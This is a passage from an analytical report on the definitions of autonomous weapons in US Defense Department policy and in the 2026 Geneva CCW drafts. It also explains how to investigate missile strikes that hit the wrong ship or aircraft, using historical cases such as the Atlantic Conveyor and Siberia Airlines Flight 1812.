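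The clause also sets no minimum probability. In the earlier ship example, the chance that the chosen ship was alone in the search area fell from 85% after two minutes to under 1% after twenty. If the crew had no way to get a newer report, both shots could meet the clause as written.

"Maximize" is a demanding standard in one respect: procedures fall short if they let crews fire without asking for a new position that a patrol aircraft could have supplied. In a related glossary entry, the Pentagon defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The LOAL clause probably works the same way, because holding fire is always safest and a literal reading of "maximize" would therefore forbid firing at all. A reviewer should ask what probability the programme considered acceptable, and who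 accepted it.

Two other phrases leave gaps. The clause refers to "targets" in the basket, but the glossary doesn't define the term. If a ferry isn't a target, a basket containing one frigate and five ferries holds only the selected target, so the clause doesn't protect the ferries. Counting every object the seeker might accept would be safer. The clause also covers only the moment "when the seeker activates". This works for a missile that hits seconds later, but not for a loitering munition whose camera runs for half an hour while vehicles come and go.

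The Council on Foreign Relations, discussing the policy before its 2023 revision, says the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs and loitering munitions waiting to attack a pre-selected target. That is accurate only when an operator has selected the target and the procedures satisfy the clause.

### One missile in two classes

These definitions account for the US delegation's example, described earlier, of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at one identified tank, because the operator has selected an individual target. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to find tanks, because the operator has then selected only a type of target.

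Whether the missile needs senior review depends on which of these uses the army intends. If the army plans both, the missile needs the review, even if crews will almost always fire it at identified tanks. If the army plans only to fire it at identified tanks, the missile doesn't need the review, but commanders may not send it to search for targets without separate approval. A missile already in service also needs the review if engineers add a search mode, because the Pentagon treats the modified missile as a new autonomous weapon.

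The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the definitions as imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their operating mode. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one label for each model of weapon, but less so for a reviewer who classifies each use separately, as the tank example suggests.

After a strike, the investigator should compare the commander's order with the uses the Pentagon approved. Suppose an army has approved a missile only for tanks that crews have identified, and a commander orders a crew to fire it at "any armour in the valley". The commander has broken the policy even if the missile hits an enemy tank. If the crew instead fires at an identified tank and the seeker locks onto a bus, that doesn't make the missile autonomous. The Pentagon calls this an "unintended engagement",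 and the investigator should ask whether the procedures kept buses out of the seeker's search area.

### A borderline case: LRASM

The anti-ship missile LRASM is harder to classify. DOT&E's description of it, as a missile that locates and identifies its target with its own sensors, would fit any of these orders:

| Order | What the operator selected | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sink the destroyer that a patrol aircraft reported at this position | One ship | Semi-autonomous, subject to the LOAL clause |
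| Attack the flotilla of four ships at this position | A specific target group | Semi-autonomous, subject to the LOAL clause |
| Sink any destroyer of this model in the strait | A type of ship and an area | Autonomous |

Under the second order, the missile may choose among the four ships and still be semi-autonomous.

The first order becomes difficult if other ships are nearby, because even good procedures may not keep them out of the basket during a long flight into busy water. The Navy could then rely on another part of the definition, which lets a semi-autonomous weapon use software to acquire, track and identify potential targets and to home in on selected ones, provided an operator still decides which targets to select. It could argue that other ships can be in the basket without making the weapon autonomous, because the missile is only finding the one the operator picked. The directive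 doesn't settle whether a LOAL missile can qualify in this way without also meeting the LOAL clause.

Whether the argument works depends on which ships the software can tell apart. If the chosen destroyer is the only warship among a dozen merchant vessels, good recognition software might find it reliably. If there are two destroyers of the same model, software that recognises only the model can't distinguish the one the operator selected, so the missile's own rule for choosing between them determines which one it hits.

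"Semi-autonomous" is therefore a reasonable label for LRASM when the crew has selected a ship or flotilla and has a recent position for it. The label is hard to defend when the crew fires from long range, using an old position report, into waters where several similar ships are sailing. A reviewer can't settle the question from the published tests, and should ask the Navy for the firing procedures and for results from tests with lookalike ships present.

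### What the label changes

According to Lawfare, the directive sets out when a system needs an extra level of scrutiny. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

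A semi-autonomous weapon still needs a legal review and realistic testing, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also finish its attack within the time and area that commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review, including one check that matters a great deal for LOAL missiles. Since 2023, the three officials have had to verify before formal development that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", such as the risk to a ferry near a frigate. The directive's general policy for all weapons doesn't include this requirement, so for a semi-autonomous missile the reviewer has to raise the risk to the ferry in the legal review or the test plan.

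Little public evidence shows how the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. LRASM was well into development by then, so the Pentagon had apparently either classed it as semi-autonomous or waived the requirement. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

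The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. A legislative provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and to explain the reason.

The most useful document for a reviewer is probably the record of why a weapon did not need senior review. The 2023 text calls for acquisition rules that require programmes to record this decision before formal development and again before fielding. Comparing the two records could show whether the intended targets or procedures changed in between.

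### Intent or capability?

Critics, including the physicist Mark Gubrud, object that a definition based on intent allows a missile that picks among ships to avoid senior review. The navy only has to state that crews will fire it at ships they have selected. But the same seeker could search a strait for any destroyer, and in a war the navy might quickly decide to use it that way. It would then be too late to run the tests that senior reviewers might have required.

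The directive's wording makes this objection stronger. It defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend. Some missiles fit both definitions. The directive resolves the overlap in favour of intent by exempting from senior review weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a definition based on capability, which would cover any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. CSIS is mainly concerned with software that assigns targets to large numbers of drones, but the definition would also seem to cover any missile seeker that can lock onto one of several objects by itself.

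Defenders of the present approach reply that this would cover decades of ordinary homing weapons. The Fido torpedo of 1943 could home on the sound of any propeller it detected, and a heat-seeking missile fired without a lock can take the first aircraft it detects. If all of these were autonomous, the label would no longer distinguish a missile fired at one known aircraft from a drone sent to search for trucks. Senior officials would also have to spend time on upgrades to familiar missiles instead of on weapons that search.

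The reply is a convincing argument against using capability alone, but it doesn't solve the critics' main problem, which is that a statement of intent is easy to make and hard to check. The Pentagon could keep its definitions and require better proof. It could make a programme that calls its missile semi-autonomous state the lowest acceptable chance that the missile will home in on the selected target, and show in tests that its procedures achieve it. The programme could also lock the software so that crews can't enter an order containing only a target class and an area, which would be much stronger evidence of intent than a sentence in a manual.

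Such a change would fit the approach of *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Reviewers can already attach conditions to the class they assign, for example: "The weapon is semi-autonomous when the crew has identified the ship and the seeker activates within three minutes of the last sighting. It is autonomous when the order names only a type of ship and an area. It has not been assessed for other uses."

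## Reading the exclusion for chosen targets in the Geneva text

In 2026 governments meeting in Geneva drafted a description of autonomous weapons that excludes weapons whose targets people have chosen. This exclusion determines how the text treats most LOAL missiles. Delegations were still arguing about the exclusion's wording in the final week of talks.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Decisions require consensus, so any state can block one. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements of an instrument", points that could later go into a treaty or a weaker document.

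The main public record of the last session, held from 31 August to 4 September, is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts. Speech-recognition software produced them and they are not official records, so the delegations' positions below are paraphrases. The short quotations are draft wording that the chair or a delegate read aloud.

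The description doesn't ban anything. As Pakistan pointed out, the prohibitions and limits are in other paragraphs. France added that a weapon outside the description is still subject to the laws of war. A crew firing an excluded missile therefore has the same duty to verify its target as any other crew.

### How the sentence changed

The draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The 2026 drafts qualify this in a subparagraph with two sentences:

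- Under the first sentence, a weapon stays inside the description even if a person designed it, programmed it or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".
- Under the second sentence, a weapon falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target.

The subparagraph was numbered 1A in the June text and became 25A when the chair put that text into a draft final report in July. The wording on what people must determine changed several times.

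| Date in 2026 | What people must determine |
|---|---|
| March | "the specific target or targets" |
| 5 June (1A) and 7 July (25A) | "the specific target or group of targets" |
| 11 August | "the specific target or specific group of targets" |
| 31 August, afternoon | The August wording, "and the moment of engagement" |

Norway had accepted that a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to count as autonomous. In return, the first sentence had made clear that setting a target's parameters in advance would not exclude a weapon from the description. Norway called the June text a marked step back because the second sentence narrowed the description again after Norway's concession.

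None of these versions mentions launch or lock-on. A drone pilot who marks a truck ten minutes after take-off is carrying out the attack, so the exclusion can apply even though the lock comes after launch. It can also apply when a headquarters planner chose the target days earlier, whereas a literal reading of the US directive does not cover that planner.

The verb also changed from "chooses" in March to "determines" in June. Under either verb, it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when an operator only accepts a target suggested by software.

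### The US argument for leaving out LOAL missiles

The United States argued for excluding LOAL missiles in a working paper of September 2025. According to Sari, it argued that the operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find and lock onto the intended target. On this view, the person has already chosen the target, and the seeker only carries out that choice.

This argument is good when the expectation is well founded. In the earlier ship example, a crew relying on a twenty-minute-old sighting would usually have been wrong to expect it.

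The exclusion in the Geneva drafts lacks the US condition about procedures and the acquisition basket. If a crew fires at one frigate using an old position when it could easily have got a new one, the missile probably fails the US test for a semi-autonomous weapon. The June wording still excludes the missile from the description of autonomous weapons, because the crew determined a specific target.

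The June text refers to the target "to be engaged by the system", which could mean the ship the crew intends to hit or the ship the missile will attack. On the second, stricter reading, a crew that can't predict which ship the seeker will select hasn't determined the target. The same ambiguity affects the legal duty to verify objectives "to be attacked". Israel's position at the session fits the first reading better, since Israel treated the human judgement as complete once people had picked the target.

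### "Specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets"

The June wording left it unclear whether "specific" applied to the group as well as to the single target. A commander who ordered an attack on "enemy tanks" might have claimed to have determined a group of targets. In August the chair added a second "specific" to prevent this.

The ICRC wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, the ICRC feared that states could still read the first phrase as a class, such as tanks in general. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over a long period. Bangladesh said that with a "specific group of targets" the weapon might pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas "group of specific targets" means that a person has determined each one.

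The chair had deliberately avoided the ICRC's word order. He argued that if every member of a group has to be a specific target, the word "group" adds nothing, and the sentence might as well refer to a "specific target or targets". Mexico proposed that phrase, and Pakistan preferred it because it was close to the March wording.

Pakistan also distrusted the reference to groups because, it said, armed forces in practice determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If "vehicles with this radar signature" counted as a specific group, the second sentence would cancel the first and the description would cover very little. Pakistan could accept the August wording if the record showed that characteristics alone don't make a specific group.

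The choice of wording matters most for weapons that attack a formation. A crew might identify one column of tanks and release a weapon that selects vehicles within it. The chair's August wording excludes this weapon because the column is a specific group. The ICRC's wording would exclude it only if people had also determined the individual tanks. The ICRC's wording is therefore the better guide to whether a person chose the tank that was hit. The chair's is closer to US policy, which also accepts one discrete formation as a target group.

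#### Norway's narrow reading

On 1 September, after talking to the chair, Norway explained what it understood the August wording to exclude. The United Nations transcript records two cases. In one, the operator has determined a single, highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate. In the other, the operator has determined one group, without having to single out each member. The members share an identity because they are together in space and time, as in a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road.

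Under Norway's reading, the exclusion doesn't cover a weapon sent to attack three chosen fighters in different parts of the battlefield, because they are more than one target and being enemy fighters doesn't make them a specific group.

This result is strange if the exclusion is meant to reflect human choice. The weapon stays inside the description when a commander individually picks three trucks in three villages, but falls outside it when a commander picks a convoy of thirty tanks without choosing any of them individually. The March wording would reverse both results.

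Norway's reading does have a practical advantage, because a convoy on one road is easier to watch than three trucks in different villages, and the weapon has a smaller area to search. It therefore works better as a limit on risk than as a test of who chose the target.

### The dispute about time

#### Brazil and Ireland

Brazil accepted that the exclusion was meant to keep ordinary fire-and-forget weapons out of the description. These work for a fairly short time, so their operators have a better idea of the circumstances in which they will strike. Brazil was concerned about a loitering munition that is sent after a specific target but might search for hours or days while the situation changes. It considered the problems with such a weapon effectively the same as those of an autonomous one, especially if the weapon targeted people.

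It therefore proposed that a weapon should fall outside the description only if people both chose the target and determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

Ireland supported the addition. It argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The June wording did not account for this, which left a loophole.

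Information about where a target is can go out of date, and so can information about what it is doing and what surrounds it. A mobile rocket launcher that drives at 40 km/h could be up to 240 kilometres away after six hours, and the first similar launcher the weapon finds may be a different one. Outdated information about location therefore makes it less likely that the person's choice determines what the weapon hits. Even if the weapon finds the right launcher, the launcher may now be parked beside a clinic. In that case the person's choice still determines what the weapon hits, but the change in surroundings can make the attack unlawful.

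#### The chair's compromise

That afternoon the chair added "and the moment of engagement" to cover weapons that stay dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. Several states objected that nobody can know that moment in advance:

- Britain mentioned mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions.
- Singapore pointed out that even the operator of an ordinary missile or torpedo can't specify when it will reach a moving target.
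- India gave the example of a cruise missile, whose target people know but whose exact moment of impact they may not.

Delegations disagreed even about whether the new words would broaden or narrow the exclusion. Nigeria worried that they would broaden it. Turkey and Pakistan both thought they would narrow it, because people would have to determine two things instead of one. Turkey opposed the words because fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions could then fall outside the exclusion even when a person had designated the target. Pakistan welcomed the narrowing. Turkey and Pakistan's reading is better, since every extra condition on an exclusion makes it harder to meet.

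#### Israel and China

According to the United Nations transcript, Israel replied the next morning that the essential question is who determines the target, not when that decision takes effect. Once the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement.

This is convincing for a fixed target such as a refinery. But if the target is a truck among similar trucks, the length of the search affects whether the commander or the weapon determines which truck is hit. After a long search, the weapon may have to identify the truck the commander meant, and it may pick the wrong one.

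China objected that armed forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators can't know when something will set them off. Requiring people to determine the moment would make the description cover many non-autonomous weapons. China was willing to treat the moment as a factor that states "may" consider, depending on the operation, but not as a condition.

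The mine laid on a road is a weaker example than it looks, because such a mine normally has no specific target and so doesn't qualify for the exclusion even without the new words. India's cruise missile is a stronger example, because people have determined its target and only the moment is uncertain.

#### Other ways to write it

Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances of engagement", and Brazil agreed. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would let planners set a period instead of an exact moment. Setting a period is more practical, but a permissive commander could make it three days long. Bangladesh had already warned that a broad time window might satisfy the chair's wording while leaving the time of the strike to the weapon.

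Singapore then questioned the verb, arguing that people can set limits on a mission but can't determine the weather or what the enemy does. It suggested that people should instead "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea agreed. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose, because states could exclude a weapon because of its chosen target even when its operators had no idea what the circumstances would be.

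Both objections have merit. Nobody can determine the circumstances of a strike six hours ahead, but a paragraph in a planning file might be enough to count as "taking them into account". A reviewer can avoid the problem by asking what people knew about the target and its surroundings at launch, and how long that information was likely to stay accurate.

Singapore, India and Japan also pointed out that paragraph 38 already dealt with duration and geographical area. But its measures cover only weapons that fit the description, so they don't apply to a loitering munition that is excluded because a person chose its target. The ICRC noted, in the United Nations transcript for 1 September, that the paragraph also set no maximum area or time.

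### Three engagements under the rival wordings

The differences are easier to see with particular attacks. Suppose that:

- **Frigate:** An officer picks one enemy frigate and fires a missile at it. The seeker switches on ten minutes after the last sighting.
- **Convoy:** A crew identifies one convoy of tanks on a road and releases a weapon that selects vehicles within it. Nobody has picked out an individual tank, and the attack takes less than a minute.
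- **Launcher:** Staff pick one mobile rocket launcher and send a loitering munition to find it. The munition can search for six hours and has no data link.

In the table, "out" means the exclusion applies and the weapon falls outside the description of autonomous weapons. "In" means the exclusion does not apply. The first four rows compare wordings about the target, and the last four add different conditions to the August wording. The results are based on reading "target" as the one people intend to hit.

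| Wording | Frigate | Convoy | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: "specific target or targets" | Out | In | Out |
| June: "specific target or group of targets" | Out | Out | Out |
| August: "specific group of targets" | Out | Out | Out |
| ICRC: "group of specific targets" | Out | In | Out |
| Chair: adds "the moment of engagement" | In, if this means an exact time | In, if this means an exact time | In |
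| Britain: adds "circumstances of engagement" | Depends on what the crew knows about nearby ships | Probably out | Probably in |
| United States: adds "the timing of the attack" | Out | Out | Unclear, since a six-hour limit might be enough |
| Singapore: adds taking "anticipated circumstances" into account | Out, if planners did so | Out, if planners did so | Out, if planners did so |

The first four rows all treat the launcher and the frigate the same way, which was Brazil's complaint. Moving "specific" changes the result only for the convoy. A state that wanted to cover long searches needed wording about time or circumstances, because changing the description of the group would not have helped.

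The June and August wordings give the same results here because all three attacks have a definite target or formation. The results could differ for a weapon sent to find "any tank in the valley", since a commander could more easily call those tanks a group under the June text. Pakistan regarded a weapon that searches a wide area for a category of object as the central case the description should cover.

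An "out" classification is weak evidence that a person chose the object hit. In the earlier example, the frigate missile had only a 50% chance of locking on to the right ship, and nobody chose the tank destroyed in the convoy attack. An "in" classification can also mislead. If the frigate was alone in the acquisition basket, the officer's choice determined what the missile would hit, regardless of what the officer knew about the exact moment. An investigator who reads that a weapon was "not autonomous under the Geneva text" still needs to find out which object someone chose and whether the weapon hit it.

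### What the group adopted

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair told a preparatory meeting the following week. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September and reports that the text was not yet public.

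Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25 and addressed the dispute about groups. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. He said the exclusion does not apply if they have determined only a category or class and the weapon selects objects within it.

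No delegation challenged this when he invited comments. It answers the ICRC's main worry, because "tanks in general" can't count as a specific group. It also confirms that a weapon can be excluded even when nobody has chosen the individual vehicle it hits. It doesn't settle whether Norway was right that several separate targets fall outside the exclusion.

The chair also explained that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. Because the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, a reviewer should apply it to each intended use of a missile, as with the US directive.

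His statement didn't mention timing or circumstances, so it doesn't show whether any version of Brazil's addition survived. The source to rely on for that is paragraph 25A in the official final report, not the June draft or a proposal made during the session. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

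#### The November decision

The experts recommended that the treaty's members endorse the elements at their review conference in November and decide how to continue the work. Many states wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but the conference ended on 21 November without one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and that states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

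*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the decision more hopefully, as opening a path towards an international agreement. Work on an instrument continues, but states have not committed to a binding treaty.

Paragraph 25A therefore doesn't give a reviewer a new legal test. It is labelled a working characterisation, and another part of the paragraph lets states later modify it or include or exclude particular types of weapon. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations.

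The paragraph is still evidence of what governments were prepared to accept in September 2026. A reviewer who relies on it should quote the adopted sentence with its date, and state separately what the armed force's own policy requires. If a manufacturer claims that its loitering munition falls outside the description, the reviewer should ask which wording the claim relies on, who determines the target, and how long the weapon can search for it.

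## Examining a strike that hit the wrong object

Suppose a missile meant for a frigate destroys a ferry. Either an officer picked the ferry, believing it was the frigate, or the officer picked the frigate and the seeker locked onto the ferry. The wreck looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better training or a clearer picture of the target might prevent the first mistake. The second calls for a change to the seeker or to the rules for firing the missile.

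To tell the two apart, an investigator has to identify the object a person meant to hit, the object that person marked, and the object the weapon hit.

| Meant to hit | Marked | Hit | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate | Ferry | Ferry | A person chose the wrong object |
| Frigate | Frigate | Ferry | The seeker, or the data sent to it, led the weapon to the wrong object |
| Frigate | Ferry | Frigate | Two errors cancelled out |
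| Any warship in the strait | Nothing | Ferry | Nobody chose an individual object, and the software accepted a wrong one |

When an officer marked the frigate and the missile hit the ferry, the seeker isn't always at fault. A software error on the firing ship might have sent the missile the position of the ferry, 3 kilometres away. In that case, the officer chose correctly and the seeker found a vessel at the position it was given.

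Even when the seeker clearly made an error, somebody fired with a ferry close by or didn't check for one. The investigator should report separately which step picked the wrong object and which earlier decision made it possible for the seeker to pick it.

### The records that settle it

Investigators rely mostly on six kinds of record. Telemetry, in the third row, means measurements a weapon sends back by radio during flight.

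| Record | What it shows | Sign of a human error | Sign of a seeker error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's screen recording | What the operator saw and marked | The mark is on the object that the weapon hit | The mark is on a different object |
| Release data | The time of release and the position or aimpoint sent to the weapon | The data match the object that the weapon hit | The data match the object the operator marked, which the weapon didn't hit |
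| Seeker video or telemetry | When the seeker locked, on what, and whether the lock moved | One lock, on the marked object, until impact | A first lock on another object, or a lock that moved |
| Loaded target profile | What the weapon would accept | Somebody loaded the wrong profile | The object doesn't fit the profile, but the software accepted it |
| Software settings | The match threshold, the search area and any permission to attack a substitute | Somebody allowed substitutes or set the threshold too low | The settings should have ruled the object out |
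| Positions of other objects nearby | What the seeker could have found | The object hit was where the operator believed the target to be | The chosen object and the object hit were both within reach |

Investigators should examine the screen recording and the release data first, because these record what people chose before anyone knew the result. Witness statements are weaker evidence of those choices, because the crew gives them after learning what the missile hit.

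Seeker telemetry is the most direct evidence of what the weapon did, but a fire-and-forget missile may not transmit any. Engineers can partly make up for missing telemetry by running the same software, profile and settings against a simulation of the scene. If the simulated seeker locks onto the ferry in 90 runs out of 100, the officer's choice had little influence on the result, and testers should have found the problem years earlier. If it locks onto the ferry in 2 runs, a seeker error is still possible, but the investigator should look again at what the officer marked.

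Investigators need to copy the profile and settings before a crew overwrites them by loading the next mission. In some cases, another country may hold the records. On 28 March 2003 an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a British combat vehicle in Iraq, killing one soldier and wounding four. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, Britain delayed its own Board of Inquiry until the American report became available that December, then had trouble persuading the United States to declassify it. A heavily redacted version came out in September 2005. Allies who plan to fight together could agree on access to such records beforehand.

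### Four misdirected missiles

In each of these cases, a missile apparently hit something other than the object its crew had chosen.

| Case | Meant to hit | When the seeker locked | What else was within reach | Could anyone redirect it? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | A British aircraft carrier | In flight, and probably again after passing decoys | Decoys, a frigate and a container ship | No | Probably the seeker's selection |
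| *Jag Vivek*, 1988 | An old ship used as a target | In flight, by the US Navy's account | A freighter | No | Clearing the area, then the seeker's selection |
| Flight 1812, 2001 | A target drone | Unknown | An airliner | Disputed | Clearing the airspace, then the guidance |
| *Konarak*, 2020 | A practice target | Probably in flight | The ship that had placed the target | Unknown | Keeping a safe distance, then probably the seeker's selection |

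These failures don't give an error rate, because they are the cases that became public and there is no matching count of shots in which the seeker locked onto the right object. Argentina fired seven Exocet missiles in the 1982 war and hit three ships, but that count doesn't show how many missiles hit the ship their crew had picked.

Three of the four accidents happened during exercises. That may be because everyone in an exercise knows the intended target, so a wrong hit is obvious. In war, a missile that sinks a different enemy ship can be mistaken for a success.

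#### *Atlantic Conveyor*, 25 May 1982

Two Argentine Navy aircraft fired two Exocets at the British carrier group near the Falkland Islands. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve men died. People have disagreed about whether one or both missiles hit. The official Board of Inquiry, which Think Defence quotes, found that both did, and Royal Museums Greenwich also gives two missiles and twelve deaths.

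The Exocet's designers meant the pilot to choose the target. *The Exocet Threat* explains that the aircraft had the better radar, so its pilot would identify the right ship and the missile would fly straight towards it. The missile turned on its own radar only near the end of its flight, in case the ship had moved. By then the pilots had turned for home and couldn't correct a mistake.

The most detailed reconstruction is *Atlantic Conveyor*, by Brooks, the ship's doctor. The pilots' radar detected one small target with two large ones behind it, and the pilots picked the largest. Brooks concludes from the recorded bearings and distances that the small target was the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*, the large ones were the carrier HMS *Hermes* and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, and the pilots had picked *Hermes*.

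The missiles switched on their radars about five miles from *Hermes*'s original position. Both warships had fired chaff, a radar-reflecting decoy, and Brooks thinks it may have distracted the missiles at first. After passing *Ambuscade* they appeared to search for a new target. *Hermes* had turned its narrow bow towards them, while the *Atlantic Conveyor* was showing much more of its side. Witnesses on the carrier's bridge saw the missiles head straight for *Hermes*, then veer away at the last moment.

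A Soviet naval officer, whose account the U.S. Naval Institute (1986) summarises, similarly wrote that chaff diverted the missile from *Hermes* and that it then locked onto the *Atlantic Conveyor*, four miles away. A sailor from the British warship HMS *Alacrity* remembered the distance as about a mile. The difference matters to a reviewer because a seeker with a four-mile range can search 16 times the area of one with a one-mile range.

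A British mistake may also have affected which ship the missiles hit. They came from a bearing of 310°, so the *Atlantic Conveyor*, on a course of 170°, needed to turn 40 degrees to port, onto 130°, to point its stern at them and look as small as possible. According to Brooks, *Hermes* instead ordered it to turn to port onto course 040°, which would put it side-on to them. He suggests that somebody confused a turn of 40 degrees with a course of 040°. The task force's commander, Admiral Woodward, agreed that the ship must have turned the wrong way, but the reason is still a guess.

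The Board of Inquiry recorded that the ship was in a port turn "passing through approximately 90 degrees" when the missiles hit. If 90 degrees was its compass heading, the ship was still 40 degrees from stern-on and presented nearly two-thirds of its length to the missiles.

The pilots marked an echo on a radar screen without recognising the ship. *Hermes* and the *Atlantic Conveyor* were on the same course, so both presented the same side to the radar. Brooks infers that the pilots chose *Hermes* because it was the bulkier ship. If the echo was the *Atlantic Conveyor*, the missiles hit the ship the pilots had marked, and the mistake was human. The British commanders of *Ambuscade* and *Hermes* each thought their own ship was the target, because the two lay on the same line of sight. A recording of the Argentine radar screen, or the data the aircraft gave the missiles, could show which ship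 the pilots marked. The Board's submission file is open to readers at Kew, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*, but the British couldn't record what the pilots had marked.

Hitting the wrong ship also doesn't make the attack unlawful, because the *Atlantic Conveyor* was very probably a military objective too. It was carrying military helicopters and supplies to a war.

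#### *Jag Vivek*, 12 December 1988

During an exercise off Hawaii, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile without an explosive warhead at an old target ship. The missile instead struck the *Jag Vivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a 36-year-old crewman. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes the US Navy's explanation that the pilot had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target".

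The pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships, and the Harpoons of that period had no data link for redirecting them. According to the Navy, a person chose the target ship, but the seeker locked onto the freighter instead.

The Navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. The Navy said the ship had entered restricted waters, and that notice of the exercise had gone out four days earlier. The captain said he was following a course the Navy had given him, and that 40 minutes before the impact the missile range had told him he was clear. Both could be right, because a ship at 15 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes, so a correct all-clear could have been out of date by the time the pilot fired.

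The missile could fly its full range of 65 miles in less than six minutes. A ship at 15 knots moves only about 1.5 nautical miles in that time, so a check of the area just before firing would probably have revealed the danger. A Navy spokesman called such a check "standard practice" and said an inquiry would establish whether crews had done it.

These statements date from the first two days after the accident, so any finding based on them is provisional. The range's radio log and its plot of nearby ships at the moment of release would show whether the captain or the Navy was right.

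The spokesman also said the freighter had diverted the missile. An investigator should avoid this wording, because it makes the victim sound like the cause. The ship was sailing along when the missile's seeker locked onto it.

#### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 4 October 2001

Ukrainian forces were firing S-200 surface-to-air missiles from Crimea when a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk crashed into the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, a missile missed a target drone and homed on the airliner.

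The page quotes the final statement by the Interstate Aviation Committee, the Moscow-based body that investigated the crash. The statement identifies the warhead, the missile and the launch site. That is strong evidence of what destroyed the aircraft, but it doesn't explain why the missile hit it.

The explanation depends on where the ground radar was pointing, because the S-200 is a semi-active system. If the radar stayed pointed at the drone, the missile may have picked up an echo from the airliner farther along the same beam. If the radar was tracking the airliner, the crew's equipment was directing the missile to it, and switching the radar off might have saved the airliner.

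Public accounts conflict on whether the missile was still under control when it reached the plane. Felstead, an editor at the defence publisher Jane's, reported in *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down* that the missile had probably flown on to a new target and might not have answered commands from the ground. Andriy Kozlov, a lawyer for the Ukrainian government, told the Associated Press, in a report the Kyiv Post carried, that the investigators' papers contradicted each other. He said some described a loss of control over the missile, while others described a radar following the plane until the warhead went off.

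Kozlov was defending his client and denied that this missile had hit the airliner at all, although Ukraine had earlier conceded that its military was involved. But the contradiction he described matters because it bears on whether anybody could have intervened. He also said the launch times given in the documents differed by up to a minute. An airliner at 900 km/h travels 15 kilometres in a minute, enough to spoil any reconstruction of what the radar beam contained.

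Whatever the guidance did, somebody had chosen to fire missiles while an airliner on an international route was within range. FlightGlobal reported that a commission attributed the crash to "force majeure", an event outside anyone's control. That description makes sense for the airline, since the aircraft had no fault, but it fits the firing side poorly, because people there had decided when and where to hold the exercise.

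#### *Konarak*, 10 May 2020

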